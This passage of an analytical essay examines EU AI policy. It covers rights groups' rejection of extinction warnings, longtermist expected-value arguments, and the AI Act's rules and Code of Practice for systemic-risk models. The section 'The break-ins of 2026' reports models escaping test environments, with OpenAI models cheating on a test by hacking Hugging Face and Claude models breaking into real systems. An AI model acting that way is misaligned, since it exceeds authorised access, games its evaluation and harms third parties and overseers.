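Two months later, Parliament adopted a position that included both rules for these models and the full ban on live biometric identification that Reclaim Your Face had campaigned for.

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement to Parliament that September, in her *2023 State of the Union Address*. She urged the EU to adopt the AI Act as soon as possible and proposed an international panel of experts on AI, modelled on the one for climate change. She also offered start-ups time on European supercomputers and said that AI companies would voluntarily follow the Act's principles before it applied. Only the panel had much to do with extinction, and she wanted it to study AI's benefits as well. The rest was largely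 existing Commission policy.

### Access Now, Amnesty International and EDRi

Access Now rejected the idea of existential risk in *What you need to know about generative AI and human rights*, published on 24 May 2023, a few days before the extinction statement appeared. It wrote that systems such as GPT-4 respond to prompts much as a phone completes a text message, so there was "no danger of them seizing power and eliminating humanity". It wanted people to look instead at software that monitors workers, labels welfare claimants as fraudsters, endangers refugees through cheap translation or reinforces discriminatory policing. For the rebuttal itself, it referred readers to researchers who mostly work in the United States.

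This was a reasonable description of the chatbots of early 2023. But the signatories of the pause letter were worried about later systems, and Access Now did not explain why those would be equally harmless.

By 2024 Access Now's language had become harsher. Its paper *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance* (2024) complains of fear-mongering over "science fiction risks that will never materialize", again without giving a reason why they never will. It also describes effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and calculation how to do the most good, as a threat to rights-based regulation. Access Now argues that even the moderate organisations close to this movement take a "radically utilitarian" approach that conflicts with human rights. This criticism was only one part of a longer complaint, which began with the exemptions in the AI Act and went on to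 industry lobbying.

Two Amnesty International staff members, Eliza Campbell and Michael Kleinman, replied to the extinction statement in June 2023 with an opinion piece for the organisation, *Global* (2023). Both worked on technology companies and inequality, one of them for the American section, so their answer was not specifically European. They did not dispute that AI might cause extinction, but they found it ironic that the people issuing the warning had built the technology and had the power to make it safe. They wanted companies to apply the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights, which require a company to look for actual and potential harms, disclose them, reduce them and make amends.

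This reply was more promising than Access Now's, because a company that seriously searched for potential harms would have to include catastrophic ones. Campbell and Kleinman's own example of a harm that nobody had foreseen was Meta's role in the ethnic cleansing of the Rohingya in Myanmar. However, a company could not make amends for an extinction, and Campbell and Kleinman did not conclude that the search must include catastrophic harms.

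EDRi does not appear to have answered either warning directly. Its public letters on AI in the following years were about protecting the Act. *Open letter* (2025), with 52 signatories, opposed any delay in applying it, and *Open Letter* (2026), with 41 signatories, asked the EU institutions to reject the Commission's amendments.

### AlgorithmWatch on the assumption that AGI is inevitable

AlgorithmWatch gave by far the fullest answer, though not until September 2025. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write that the organisation takes long-term risks seriously. In a footnote, they call it appropriate that OpenAI and Anthropic test whether their models can help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. But they object to the prominence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with general cognitive abilities, and of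 superintelligence, which would exceed human abilities in most areas. They also reject longtermism, which they define as the idea that effects on the far future should dominate today's decisions.

Loi and colleagues begin by criticising technological determinism. They argue that company heads such as OpenAI's Sam Altman present AGI as inevitable. If politicians believe this, they will treat AGI as a fixed condition for every other decision rather than an outcome that a society can choose to promote or avoid. They will ask only how to make the coming system share human values, and no longer who should build AI, for what purpose and within what limits. Loi and colleagues give an environmental example. Someone who trusts that AI will soon deliver fusion power may see little reason to limit the electricity that AI companies use, but fusion might come too late, and it would not reduce the water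 consumption of data centres.

The charge of determinism fits much of what companies say, but it fits people who want to stop AI development much less well, because they wouldn't ask for a pause in something they considered unstoppable. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reports that, a month after the position paper, more than 700 scientists, politicians and celebrities called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe and has public support. Loi and colleagues also cite the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse as determinists, but one of the passages they quote is conditional on current trends continuing.

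### Multiplying a small probability by a vast population

Loi and colleagues next accuse longtermists of false precision. Longtermists often compare policies by expected value, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Loi and colleagues point out that, by this measure, even a 1% chance of affecting a practically infinite number of future people outweighs anything that affects only the present.

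Finite numbers produce the same result. Suppose 10 trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives. The figure is invented, and some longtermists use much larger ones. The table shows what a policy would achieve by reducing the probability of extinction by various amounts.

| Reduction in the probability of extinction | Expected lives saved among the 8 billion people alive | Expected future lives made possible |
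|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | 100 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 1 billion |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | 10 million |
| 1 in 200 million | 40 | 50,000 |

In the first row, the future lives amount to about twelve times the world's present population, so the policy would rank above one that saved everybody alive today. The last row is even more troubling, because reducing the risk of extinction by one in 200 million would be worth more than preventing the whole Dutch childcare benefits scandal, even if each of the 42,000 parents in it counted as a death.

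Nobody can measure probabilities as small as those in the lower rows of the table. Loi and colleagues argue that expected value works well for coin tosses, where people can observe frequencies, but that probabilities of an AI catastrophe are only the personal judgments of experts. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey of machine learning researchers in which the median answer was a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. Such a survey might conceivably distinguish 5% from 50%, but it cannot distinguish one in a million from one in 200 million, so the lower rows are useless as a guide to policy.

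The objection is weaker against an estimate of several per cent. Governments cannot wait for data on how often something happens if it would happen only once, and refusing to estimate its probability usually means treating it as zero. *Big bang, low bar* replies to a *Nature* editorial that had called for an end to talk of an AI doomsday. It argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

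Loi and colleagues also suspect that longtermists prefer risks that are easy to model. They sketch another route to disaster, in which human rights violations weaken democracy, weak democracies fail to cooperate, and humanity then cannot deal with a threat to its existence. They consider this about as plausible as a catastrophe caused by a misaligned AI, though they concede that the argument needs empirical research. The argument is an odd one for them to use, because it justifies protecting rights as a way to reduce the risk of extinction. A longtermist could accept it and count rights violations among the causes of that risk.

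*The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, makes a different criticism. It objects that longtermists do not discount the future, although policymakers normally do when they compare costs and benefits. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 10 trillion lives five hundred years from now would count for about as much as 4 million today, and the enormous numbers in the table would shrink. Discounting makes sense for money, which can earn interest, but it is harder to explain why a death should matter less because it happens later.

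### Why a rights theorist rejects the sum

Someone who starts from rights would object to the calculation even if its numbers were certain. Suppose a government could imprison a hundred innocent AI researchers without trial and thereby reduce the risk of extinction by one in a million. On the figures above, this would save 10 million lives in expectation, while a hundred people would lose their freedom.

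Loi and colleagues cite the philosopher Robert Nozick, who described rights as side-constraints, meaning limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal rather than quantities to maximise. Each of the hundred researchers has a claim against the government that does not weaken as more people would benefit. Loi and colleagues also invoke Kant's idea that a person's moral worth cannot be added up and outweighed.

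European law does not go quite so far, because most rights can be limited if the limit is proportionate, and saving lives is one of the best reasons for limiting them. But imprisoning innocent people without trial would leave nothing of their right to liberty, so the Charter would forbid it without any proportionality test.

Side-constraints restrict the means a government may use, but they give little guidance on which dangers it should address. A rule requiring companies to test powerful models before release limits their freedom to conduct a business, as rules for medicines and aircraft do, but it does not imprison anyone. A rights theorist can therefore reject the longtermist calculation entirely and still support strict laws against catastrophic risk.

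People can worry about extinction without accepting longtermism. Even when future generations are left out, as in the middle column of the table, a 1% risk corresponds to 80 million expected deaths among people already alive, roughly the death toll of the Second World War. These people have a right to life under both the Charter and the Convention. The extinction statement did not mention future generations. Loi and colleagues come close to conceding the point when they separate the "valid moral claim" that future people matter from the mathematics they dislike, but they do not discuss people who fear for those alive now.

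### The illusion of neutrality

Loi and colleagues argue that existential risk looks politically neutral because almost everyone agrees that human extinction would be bad. A politician who talks about it can avoid contested questions, such as how much power a few companies should have or who pays for the harm their products do. The mathematics adds to this impression, since a formula can include a trillion lives but has no obvious place for dignity or justice. Values that are hard to count then lose influence even though no one has argued against them.

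This seems right about how warnings of extinction can be used. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal forced ministers to admit mistakes and pay compensation, whereas a minister can call for the survival of humanity without political risk. But rights organisations also choose what to emphasise, and agreement about a problem does not make it less real.

Loi and colleagues further claim that existential risk is convenient for companies because it does not threaten their business. They argue that profits will continue if AI stays under control and will no longer matter if it does not. This would be true if companies only had to publish safety research, but campaigners have proposed more than that. A six-month pause would have cost the leading laboratories a great deal. According to Bareis and colleagues, the Center for AI Safety also helped to write a Californian bill that would have introduced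 compulsory safety tests and legal liability for large developers. The governor rejected the bill in 2024.

### Existential risk as an industry strategy

AlgorithmWatch's head of journalism made a stronger accusation in April 2026. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI executives exaggerate future dangers, which makes present harms look small and suggests that only the makers of AI can control it. He compares them with tobacco executives, who did the reverse when they met at a New York hotel in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research.

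Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing and behaviour. When the pause letter appeared, politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and the AI Act. None of the executives who signed it stopped developing models. Kayser-Bril thinks one of them, Elon Musk, had already used such a diversion in 2013, when Musk promoted a futuristic transport system to derail plans for a high-speed railway. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives agreed on the strategy in secret. He supposes that they noticed how well the story worked and carried on with it.

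An executive who signs a letter and ignores it may well be insincere, but he may also fear that rivals will overtake him if he alone stops. Kayser-Bril does not consider this second explanation. He also attributes the extinction statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who signed it, although the Center for AI Safety issued it. He writes that von der Leyen quoted the statement and pushed a few months later to water down much of the Act. In the speech where she quoted it, she asked for the Act to be adopted quickly, and the Commission proposed its package of amendments more than two years later.

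Many people who give the same warning would gain nothing from an AI company's success. More than 100 professors of AI signed the extinction statement (Brauner and Chan, *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, 2023), and the signatories of the 2025 call for a ban range from Prince Harry to Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. The Next Web noted in 2023 that many of those sounding the alarm were also resisting regulation. A company's interest in a claim is a good reason to check it carefully, but it does not make the claim false or explain why people without that interest believe it.

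### The scholars' letter to von der Leyen

In a speech on the EU budget in May 2025, von der Leyen said that she and others had thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050, but that "we expect this to happen already next year". According to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025), 73 scientists sent her a letter on 10 November asking her to withdraw the statement, which the Irish Council for Civil Liberties published. A week later the letter had more than 200 signatures.

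After a lengthy procedure, the Commission disclosed that its president had based her forecast on statements by Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The signatories call these "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology" in the text reprinted in *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), a Czech blog post. RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* quotes the Commission's answer that it was not predicting human-level AI for the following year, but that progress had been faster than older forecasts suggested.

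The scholars were criticising optimism about AI, not warnings about extinction. In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, two of them, Shrishak and Birhane (2025), fear the consequences of policies based on optimistic forecasts. The EU wants to triple its data centre capacity within five to seven years, although data centres already used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024. The two scholars also object to a Commission strategy that asks organisations to consider AI as a possible solution in every strategic decision. AlgorithmWatch had made a similar complaint about determinism two months earlier.

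The scholars were right to criticise the Commission for basing a public forecast on three company heads, whether or not the forecast comes true. Their judgment of the forecast itself now looks weaker. "Approach human reasoning" is vague, but by the summer of 2026 AI models could find and exploit unknown security flaws by themselves. Few people would have expected that from the technology Access Now had compared to a phone's autocomplete.

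### Evidence on the distraction argument

Nearly all these critics assume that attention to extinction distracts from present harms. A group of researchers made the same case in *Let's focus on AI's tangible risks*, published in The Conversation in June 2023, and added that talk of extinction causes unnecessary panic.

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this assumption in 2024 in three online experiments with 10,800 people. Some participants read five headlines about existential risk, others read headlines about present harms or AI's benefits, and a control group read none. All participants then rated how far AI could cause various harms. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely and how serious those harms would be.

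The headlines about existential risk raised participants' ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Participants considered these harms more likely than a catastrophe whichever headlines they had read.

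One result suggested that warnings about existential risk distract people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi found no such effect in the larger third experiment, and in the first experiment the same headlines increased people's rating of AI's capacity to cause present harms.

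The experiments are good evidence that reading about one danger does not make people forget another, but weaker evidence about how institutions divide their time and money. The participants lived in the United States and the United Kingdom, read a few headlines once and answered immediately. A parliamentary committee can hold only so many meetings, and a foundation cannot give the same money to two organisations. Loi and colleagues offer some evidence about AI companies. They found that Anthropic and OpenAI were advertising fewer research jobs on AI's effects on society than on more speculative dangers, but they looked at only these two companies' advertisements on a single day.

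The history of the AI Act does not support the distraction argument very well. The negotiators who replied to the pause letter added rules for general-purpose models, and the final Act still contained the biometric bans and a fundamental rights impact assessment that the Commission had not proposed. Rights organisations lost on national security, migration and police use of face recognition because national governments wanted these powers. Nobody has shown that the extinction warnings made governments want them more.

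Experts do not divide neatly into one camp concerned with present risks and another concerned with long-term ones. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose, from a list of 24, the three kinds of AI risk that worried them most for the years up to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. Weapons and cyberattacks belong to the debate on catastrophic risk, while the centralisation of power is one of AlgorithmWatch's main concerns. Loi and colleagues accept that work on present and long-term risks could in theory be complementary, but they believe this fails in practice as long as longtermists regard extinction as categorically more important.

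### The break-ins of 2026

Bareis and colleagues make the most systematic case that existential risk is speculation. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject and found many bold claims with little support, including some that loss of control depends on machines becoming conscious. Their criticism of these papers may well be justified, but they left out work without peer review, which by their own account dominates the debate. They also searched for papers in September 2024, so they could not consider the events of summer 2026.

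That July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that, to cheat on the test they were taking, the models used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet and then hacked into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Stan calls it the first documented case of its kind. It came days before the Commission gained the power to demand access to such models.

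Other companies soon reported similar events. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had disregarded evidence that their surroundings were real. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had also confirmed break-ins by their models.

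Critics have used the word "speculative" for two different claims. The first is that an AI model might act against its developer's intentions and do damage outside the laboratory. Such behaviour has been on record since 2026. The second is that it could end in human extinction, which the break-ins do not establish. The OpenAI models were only trying to get a good test result. But they pursued their assigned goal by means that nobody had authorised, as people who warn of a loss of control had described, and a more capable model could do far more damage in the same way.

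Access Now's claim that such risks "will never materialize" is therefore hard to defend, at least for small-scale loss of control. AlgorithmWatch's position is easier to defend, because it had said that highly capable models already needed urgent regulation. But when Loi and colleagues complained about speculative research, one of the job advertisements they cited was for studying misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. Ten months later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

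None of the four rights organisations appears to have revised its view of existential risk since then. Their answers to the warnings all predate the break-ins, and the most recent, Kayser-Bril's article, came out three months before them.

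## Fundamental rights and systemic risk in the rules for general-purpose models

The break-ins of 2026 fall under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which were not part of the Commission's 2021 proposal. These rules reverse Europe's usual priorities. Providers can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from 2025. Those that follow it must always assess whether a highly capable model could help someone build a biological weapon or could escape human control. They must also consider whether the model could discriminate against people on a large scale, but they have considerable freedom to conclude that this needs no further assessment. The difference comes from a few words in the Act's definition of systemic risk, its term for large-scale risks of the most capable general-purpose models.

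### How general-purpose models entered the Act

The Commission's proposal sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. A model that can write a poem, a computer program or a rejection letter has no single purpose, and the proposal had no rules for it. In November 2021 the Slovenian government, which was chairing the Council, suggested exempting such AI explicitly. A small company that built a hiring tool on someone else's model would then have been responsible for the model's faults as well as those of its own tool.

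People who disagreed about much else in AI opposed the exemption. The Future of Life Institute lobbied against it from the start. In April 2023, a month after the institute's pause letter, more than 50 researchers and organisations also opposed it in a policy brief from the AI Now Institute, an American research group. They included the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, one of the best-known critics of the pause letter. Both camps argued that large developers would pass their responsibilities on to the smaller companies that used their models.

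The Council dropped the idea of a full exemption in 2022. In June 2023 Parliament went much further and voted to require providers of "foundation models" to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. That November, France, Germany and Italy asked for codes of conduct instead of binding rules, partly to protect European developers such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

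The compromise of December 2023 has two levels of obligations. Every provider of a general-purpose model has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Testing has to begin before a model first goes on the market, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114*. Parliament had proposed a general duty to deal with risks to fundamental rights, but the compromise kept it only for models with systemic risk, and only for risks that count as systemic.

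### What counts as a systemic risk

The definition in Article 3(65) is a single long sentence.

| Words of the definition | What they require |
|---|---|
| "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models | The risk is tied to abilities at the level of the most advanced models |
| "significant impact on the Union market" | The effect in the EU is large |
| "due to their reach", or due to actual or foreseeable negative effects | The impact is large because many people use the models, or because of harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole |
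| "propagated at scale across the value chain" | The harm can spread from the model into many products built on it |

The definition of systemic risk names fundamental rights alongside public health and security, but it covers only risks "specific to" high-impact capabilities. These are capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced general-purpose models, in the wording reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu. "Specific to" could mean that only such models pose the risk, or that their advanced abilities make it considerably worse. Much weaker software can also discriminate, so the first reading could exclude discrimination from the definition.

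Under Article 51, a model belongs to the upper level if it has high-impact capabilities. *Systemic risk* (Sayssa, 2025) explains that the Act presumes this when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. A common rule of thumb estimates this total as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of text fragments used in training. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion fragments, the estimate is 6 × 10<sup>24</sup>, below the threshold. Doubling both numbers gives 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup>, well above it. The threshold is easy to check, but it measures the computation used in training and does not show whether a model is biased or dangerous.

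The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, taking into account how many businesses and individuals use it. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) gives the example of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to DeepSeek, R1 needed too little computing power to reach the threshold, but the Commission could still designate it because it has many users.

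*Recital 110*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives examples of systemic risks, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes and "illegal, false, or discriminatory content". Recitals explain a law and cannot override its articles, but courts use them to interpret unclear words. The recital says that systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach. A later passage lists weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control alongside harmful bias, discrimination and threats to privacy. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, one of whom worked on the Act for Parliament, trace most of the recital to the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, which the G7 governments agreed in 2023.

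The European Commission narrowed its account of systemic risk while experts were drafting the Code. Its *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gave weapons development, loss of control and "harmful discrimination or disinformation at scale" as examples. By March 2025, the Commission listed only weapons and loss of control there.

### The Code of Practice, draft by draft

The Act left the details of how providers should assess systemic risks to a code of practice. Independent experts wrote the drafts, and nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society commented on them. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, was one of those in charge of the chapters on risk. He had signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement.

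| Version | Discrimination | Privacy, free expression and most other rights |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | On the main list | Additional risks to consider |
| Second draft, December 2024 | On the main list, if large-scale and illegal | Additional risks to consider |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Optional | Optional |
| Final text, July 2025 | Provider must consider it, and assess it fully if it is systemic | The same |

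The third draft kept only four risks on the compulsory list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The optional list contained almost everything else that Parliament had wanted providers to examine, including discrimination, privacy, images of child sexual abuse, sexual images made without consent, environmental damage and election interference.

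For the four compulsory risks, a provider had to define levels of risk in advance, including an unacceptable one. CDT Europe, a digital rights group, welcomed this requirement in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) because it could lead a company to withhold a dangerous model, but regretted that there would be no such limit for fundamental rights. It also pointed out that outside assessors would examine only the risks the provider had selected, so they would not notice if the provider had left out discrimination.

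### The negotiators' case

On 25 March 2025, eight people who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. Carme Artigas came from the Spanish presidency of the Council, and the others came from four political groups in Parliament. They insisted that nobody had meant the assessment of risks to rights to be voluntary.

They accused the drafters of confusing two steps. A model's capabilities help determine whether the Commission should treat it as posing systemic risk. Once the Commission does so, the provider must assess all the large-scale harms the model might cause, and the definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights. In their view, the drafters had applied the capabilities condition again at the second step and so excluded risks that the Act covers. They also argued on constitutional grounds that only the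 EU's legislature may decide the essential elements of a law, so a voluntary code cannot narrow them.

About fifteen civil society groups and academics, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and CDT Europe, took the same position in *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025). The Future Society and Pour Demain, which work mainly on advanced AI, also signed.

CDT had already found support for this position elsewhere in the Act. Providers must report serious incidents, including breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. It would be strange if a provider had to report such a breach but could ignore the risk beforehand. The Commission can also replace technical standards that do not adequately address fundamental rights, though it was apparently prepared to accept a code that did not adequately address them either.

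### The drafters' case

The drafters could reply that the condition comes from the Act. Its definition of systemic risk includes the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities", and it requires providers to assess systemic risks, not every risk that a large model poses. A hiring model from 2015, without those capabilities, could already reject women unfairly. If any widespread harm counted as systemic, those words would have no effect, and courts normally assume that each part of a definition has a purpose.

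They also had practical reasons. According to CDT, the third draft acknowledged that the optional risks were serious but maintained that other rules, including the GDPR, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act's own rules for systems, dealt with them better. A laboratory can test whether a model gives useful help with a nerve agent before anyone uses it, but whether the model discriminates depends more on who uses it, on whom and for what, and the developer may not know any of this. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues also report an argument from a workshop on the draft that lighter duties would keep Europe from missing out on new AI.

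Relying on other laws leaves gaps, which CDT describes in detail. The rules for high-risk systems apply to the company that builds a hiring tool, which may be unable to remove a bias that came with the model. FRA's experiments on offensive speech had shown how a language model trained by someone else can introduce such a bias. The draft Code did not require the model's provider to tell that company how it had checked the training data for bias. The Digital Services Act's duty to assess risks to rights applies only to very large platforms and search engines. ChatGPT's designation under that law in 2026 covers only OpenAI's own service, not the products that other companies build on its models.

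CDT also disputes the claim that discrimination is unrelated to advanced capabilities. It cites research finding that larger language models understood African American English better than smaller ones but could show more prejudice against its speakers. If so, at least some discrimination increases with capability, and a provider could not exclude it even under the drafters' interpretation.

### Which reading the text supports

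The negotiators are only partly right to accuse the drafters of confusion. The drafters took their condition from the definition in Article 3(65), so it does apply to risks and not only to the choice of models. The negotiators could have left the condition out of that definition. Their 2025 account of their intentions carries little weight, because the Court of Justice interprets a law from its wording, context and purpose.

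But the third draft went further than the wording allows. The definition names fundamental rights, and Recital 110 names discrimination and privacy. Lawmakers would hardly have listed these examples if they thought such risks could never be specific to advanced models. The strict reading also has an odd result when the Commission designates a model with unremarkable abilities because it has millions of users. The provider would have no systemic risks to assess, even though the Commission had decided that the model posed them.

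The rules are probably best read as requiring providers to examine risks to fundamental rights and assess those that a model's advanced capabilities cause or substantially worsen. Under this reading, providers need not assess some forms of discrimination, but they cannot ignore fundamental rights altogether. No court has ruled on this question.

### What the final Code requires

The final Code, which the experts published on 10 July 2025, comes close to this middle position. It keeps the four compulsory risks but replaces the optional list with a process that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must follow.

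The provider first lists the potentially systemic risks that its model might pose. It must consider five types, including risks to fundamental rights, for which the Code gives non-discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression as examples. It then analyses each listed risk against the Act's conditions, which the Code repeats, including the link to high-impact capabilities. For any risk that meets them, the provider works out how the harm could occur, tests the model, decides how much risk is acceptable and reduces any risk above that level. It must take the same steps for the four compulsory risks, whatever the analysis shows.

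The critics therefore won a concession. A signatory can no longer ignore rights risks, but it is the first to decide whether those risks meet the conditions.

Suppose a company has trained a model above the threshold and expects other firms to use it to shortlist job applicants. It tests the model on 10,000 pairs of CVs that are identical except for the name. The model recommends an interview for 62% of the applicants with German names and 55% of those with Turkish names. If hiring tools based on it handle 2 million applications a year from people with Turkish names, the gap means 140,000 fewer interviews for them, and each employer would see only a small part of this.

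The company has to put discrimination on its list of risks because the Code mentions it. The harm is plainly large, concerns a fundamental right, and spreads through every tool built on the model. The remaining criterion is a link to advanced capabilities. If a much weaker model from 2022 shows an eight-point gap on the same test, the company can argue that the bias is an old problem and not specific to its new model. It may then stop assessing discrimination in the new model because earlier models showed it too.

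The result might be different if the gap remained after the company removed the names. Suppose the new model can infer an applicant's background from small details of language and career, which the old model could not do. The bias would then depend on a more advanced ability, and the company would have to treat it as a systemic risk.

The company still has to decide what gap is acceptable. For weapons or loss of control, the Code requires measurable levels based mainly on what the model can do. For discrimination, the company may use other criteria if such levels are unsuitable, and the Code sets no maximum gap. A company could accept a gap of three points, which would still mean 60,000 lost interviews a year.

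Even a company that stops early must report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, on how it looked for such risks. Officials can then question the comparison with the older model, but the applicants cannot, because the Code requires companies to publish at most a summary of the report, and only where that helps to assess or reduce systemic risks.

### What the companies' safety frameworks cover

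Signatories must also write a framework for assessing and managing systemic risks. Most large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, signed the Code in the summer of 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign has the same duties under the Act but must find its own way to show that it fulfils them.

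Many developers already had such frameworks, and the drafters cited this as a reason to keep the Code close to existing practice. According to the civil society letter of March 2025, eight of nine companies' frameworks failed to meaningfully address human rights and child sexual abuse material. Google's and Meta's frameworks did not mention bias or discrimination. Using these documents as a model for the Code therefore favoured the risks that companies had already chosen to manage.

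Later versions had much the same emphasis. OpenAI's April 2025 framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It no longer tracked persuasion, although the Code was about to make it compulsory to assess the risk of harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own framework in September 2025. Neither company set a level of discrimination above which it would not release a model.

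OpenAI and Anthropic have both published results of bias tests in the reports that accompany their models. But a poor result does not trigger safeguards comparable to those that these frameworks prescribe for a model that could help make a weapon.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not punish providers for ignoring them. In March 2026 an official complained that larger providers had been hesitant to share information (Bertuzzi, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, 2026). The AI Office gained its full powers on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models for testing, order changes and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase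 Begins*, 2026). Before the powers took effect, Virkkunen said that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies. Two days later, Virkkunen described the requests to a journalist for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give to outside evaluators, how they respond to safety recommendations and how they monitor a model after release. It also asked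 more than 30 companies about copyright.

In September a Commission spokesman said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control. He added that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

By October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *AI must remain under human direction*, 2026). In November the Commission followed up by asking about every case in which a model had broken out of its test environment, whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports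 that new frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability, are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

None of these accounts mentions a question about discrimination, privacy or free expression. Copyright comes closest, since the Charter protects intellectual property as part of the right to property, but here it protects authors and publishers. The accounts are summaries, so the requests themselves may include such questions. The emphasis on security is understandable, since models had just hacked into other organisations and the AI Office has few staff, but it also matches the Code's priorities. In its first months, the office appears to have used its powers over general-purpose models to address the risks that rights organisations discussed least.

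Companies may be able to contest even this part of the investigation. Constantin reports that lawyers think the AI Act does not cover the incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The Commission can answer that Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use. The exemption also does not cover tests in real-world conditions, though the companies had not meant to run any. The outcome also matters for rights, because a provider can correct a bias much more easily during training than after thousands of companies have built products on the model.

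Someone who suspects that a model discriminates can complain to the AI Office. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes a special channel for companies that have built a product on the model. In the hiring example, the firm that makes the shortlisting tool could use this channel if the model's provider had failed to assess the bias. The firm would have more evidence than any rejected applicant, but it might not want a dispute with its supplier.

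The AI Office's most visible work on rights concerns AI systems rather than general-purpose models. Uuk reports that the Office has drafted a template for the fundamental rights impact assessment with help from FRA and is taking comments until 15 January 2027. Some users of high-risk systems must carry out that assessment, but the duty does not extend to the companies that train general-purpose models.

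### The Scientific Panel and the Advisory Forum

Two new bodies could influence these priorities. One is the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts whom the Commission appointed in June 2026 and who can formally alert the AI Office to a systemic risk. Its chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, has spent much of his career studying existential risk at Cambridge. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel contributed questions to the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Its first areas of work are evaluations, cyber risk, weapons, loss of control, and "harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks". The panel could take up discrimination under the last heading.

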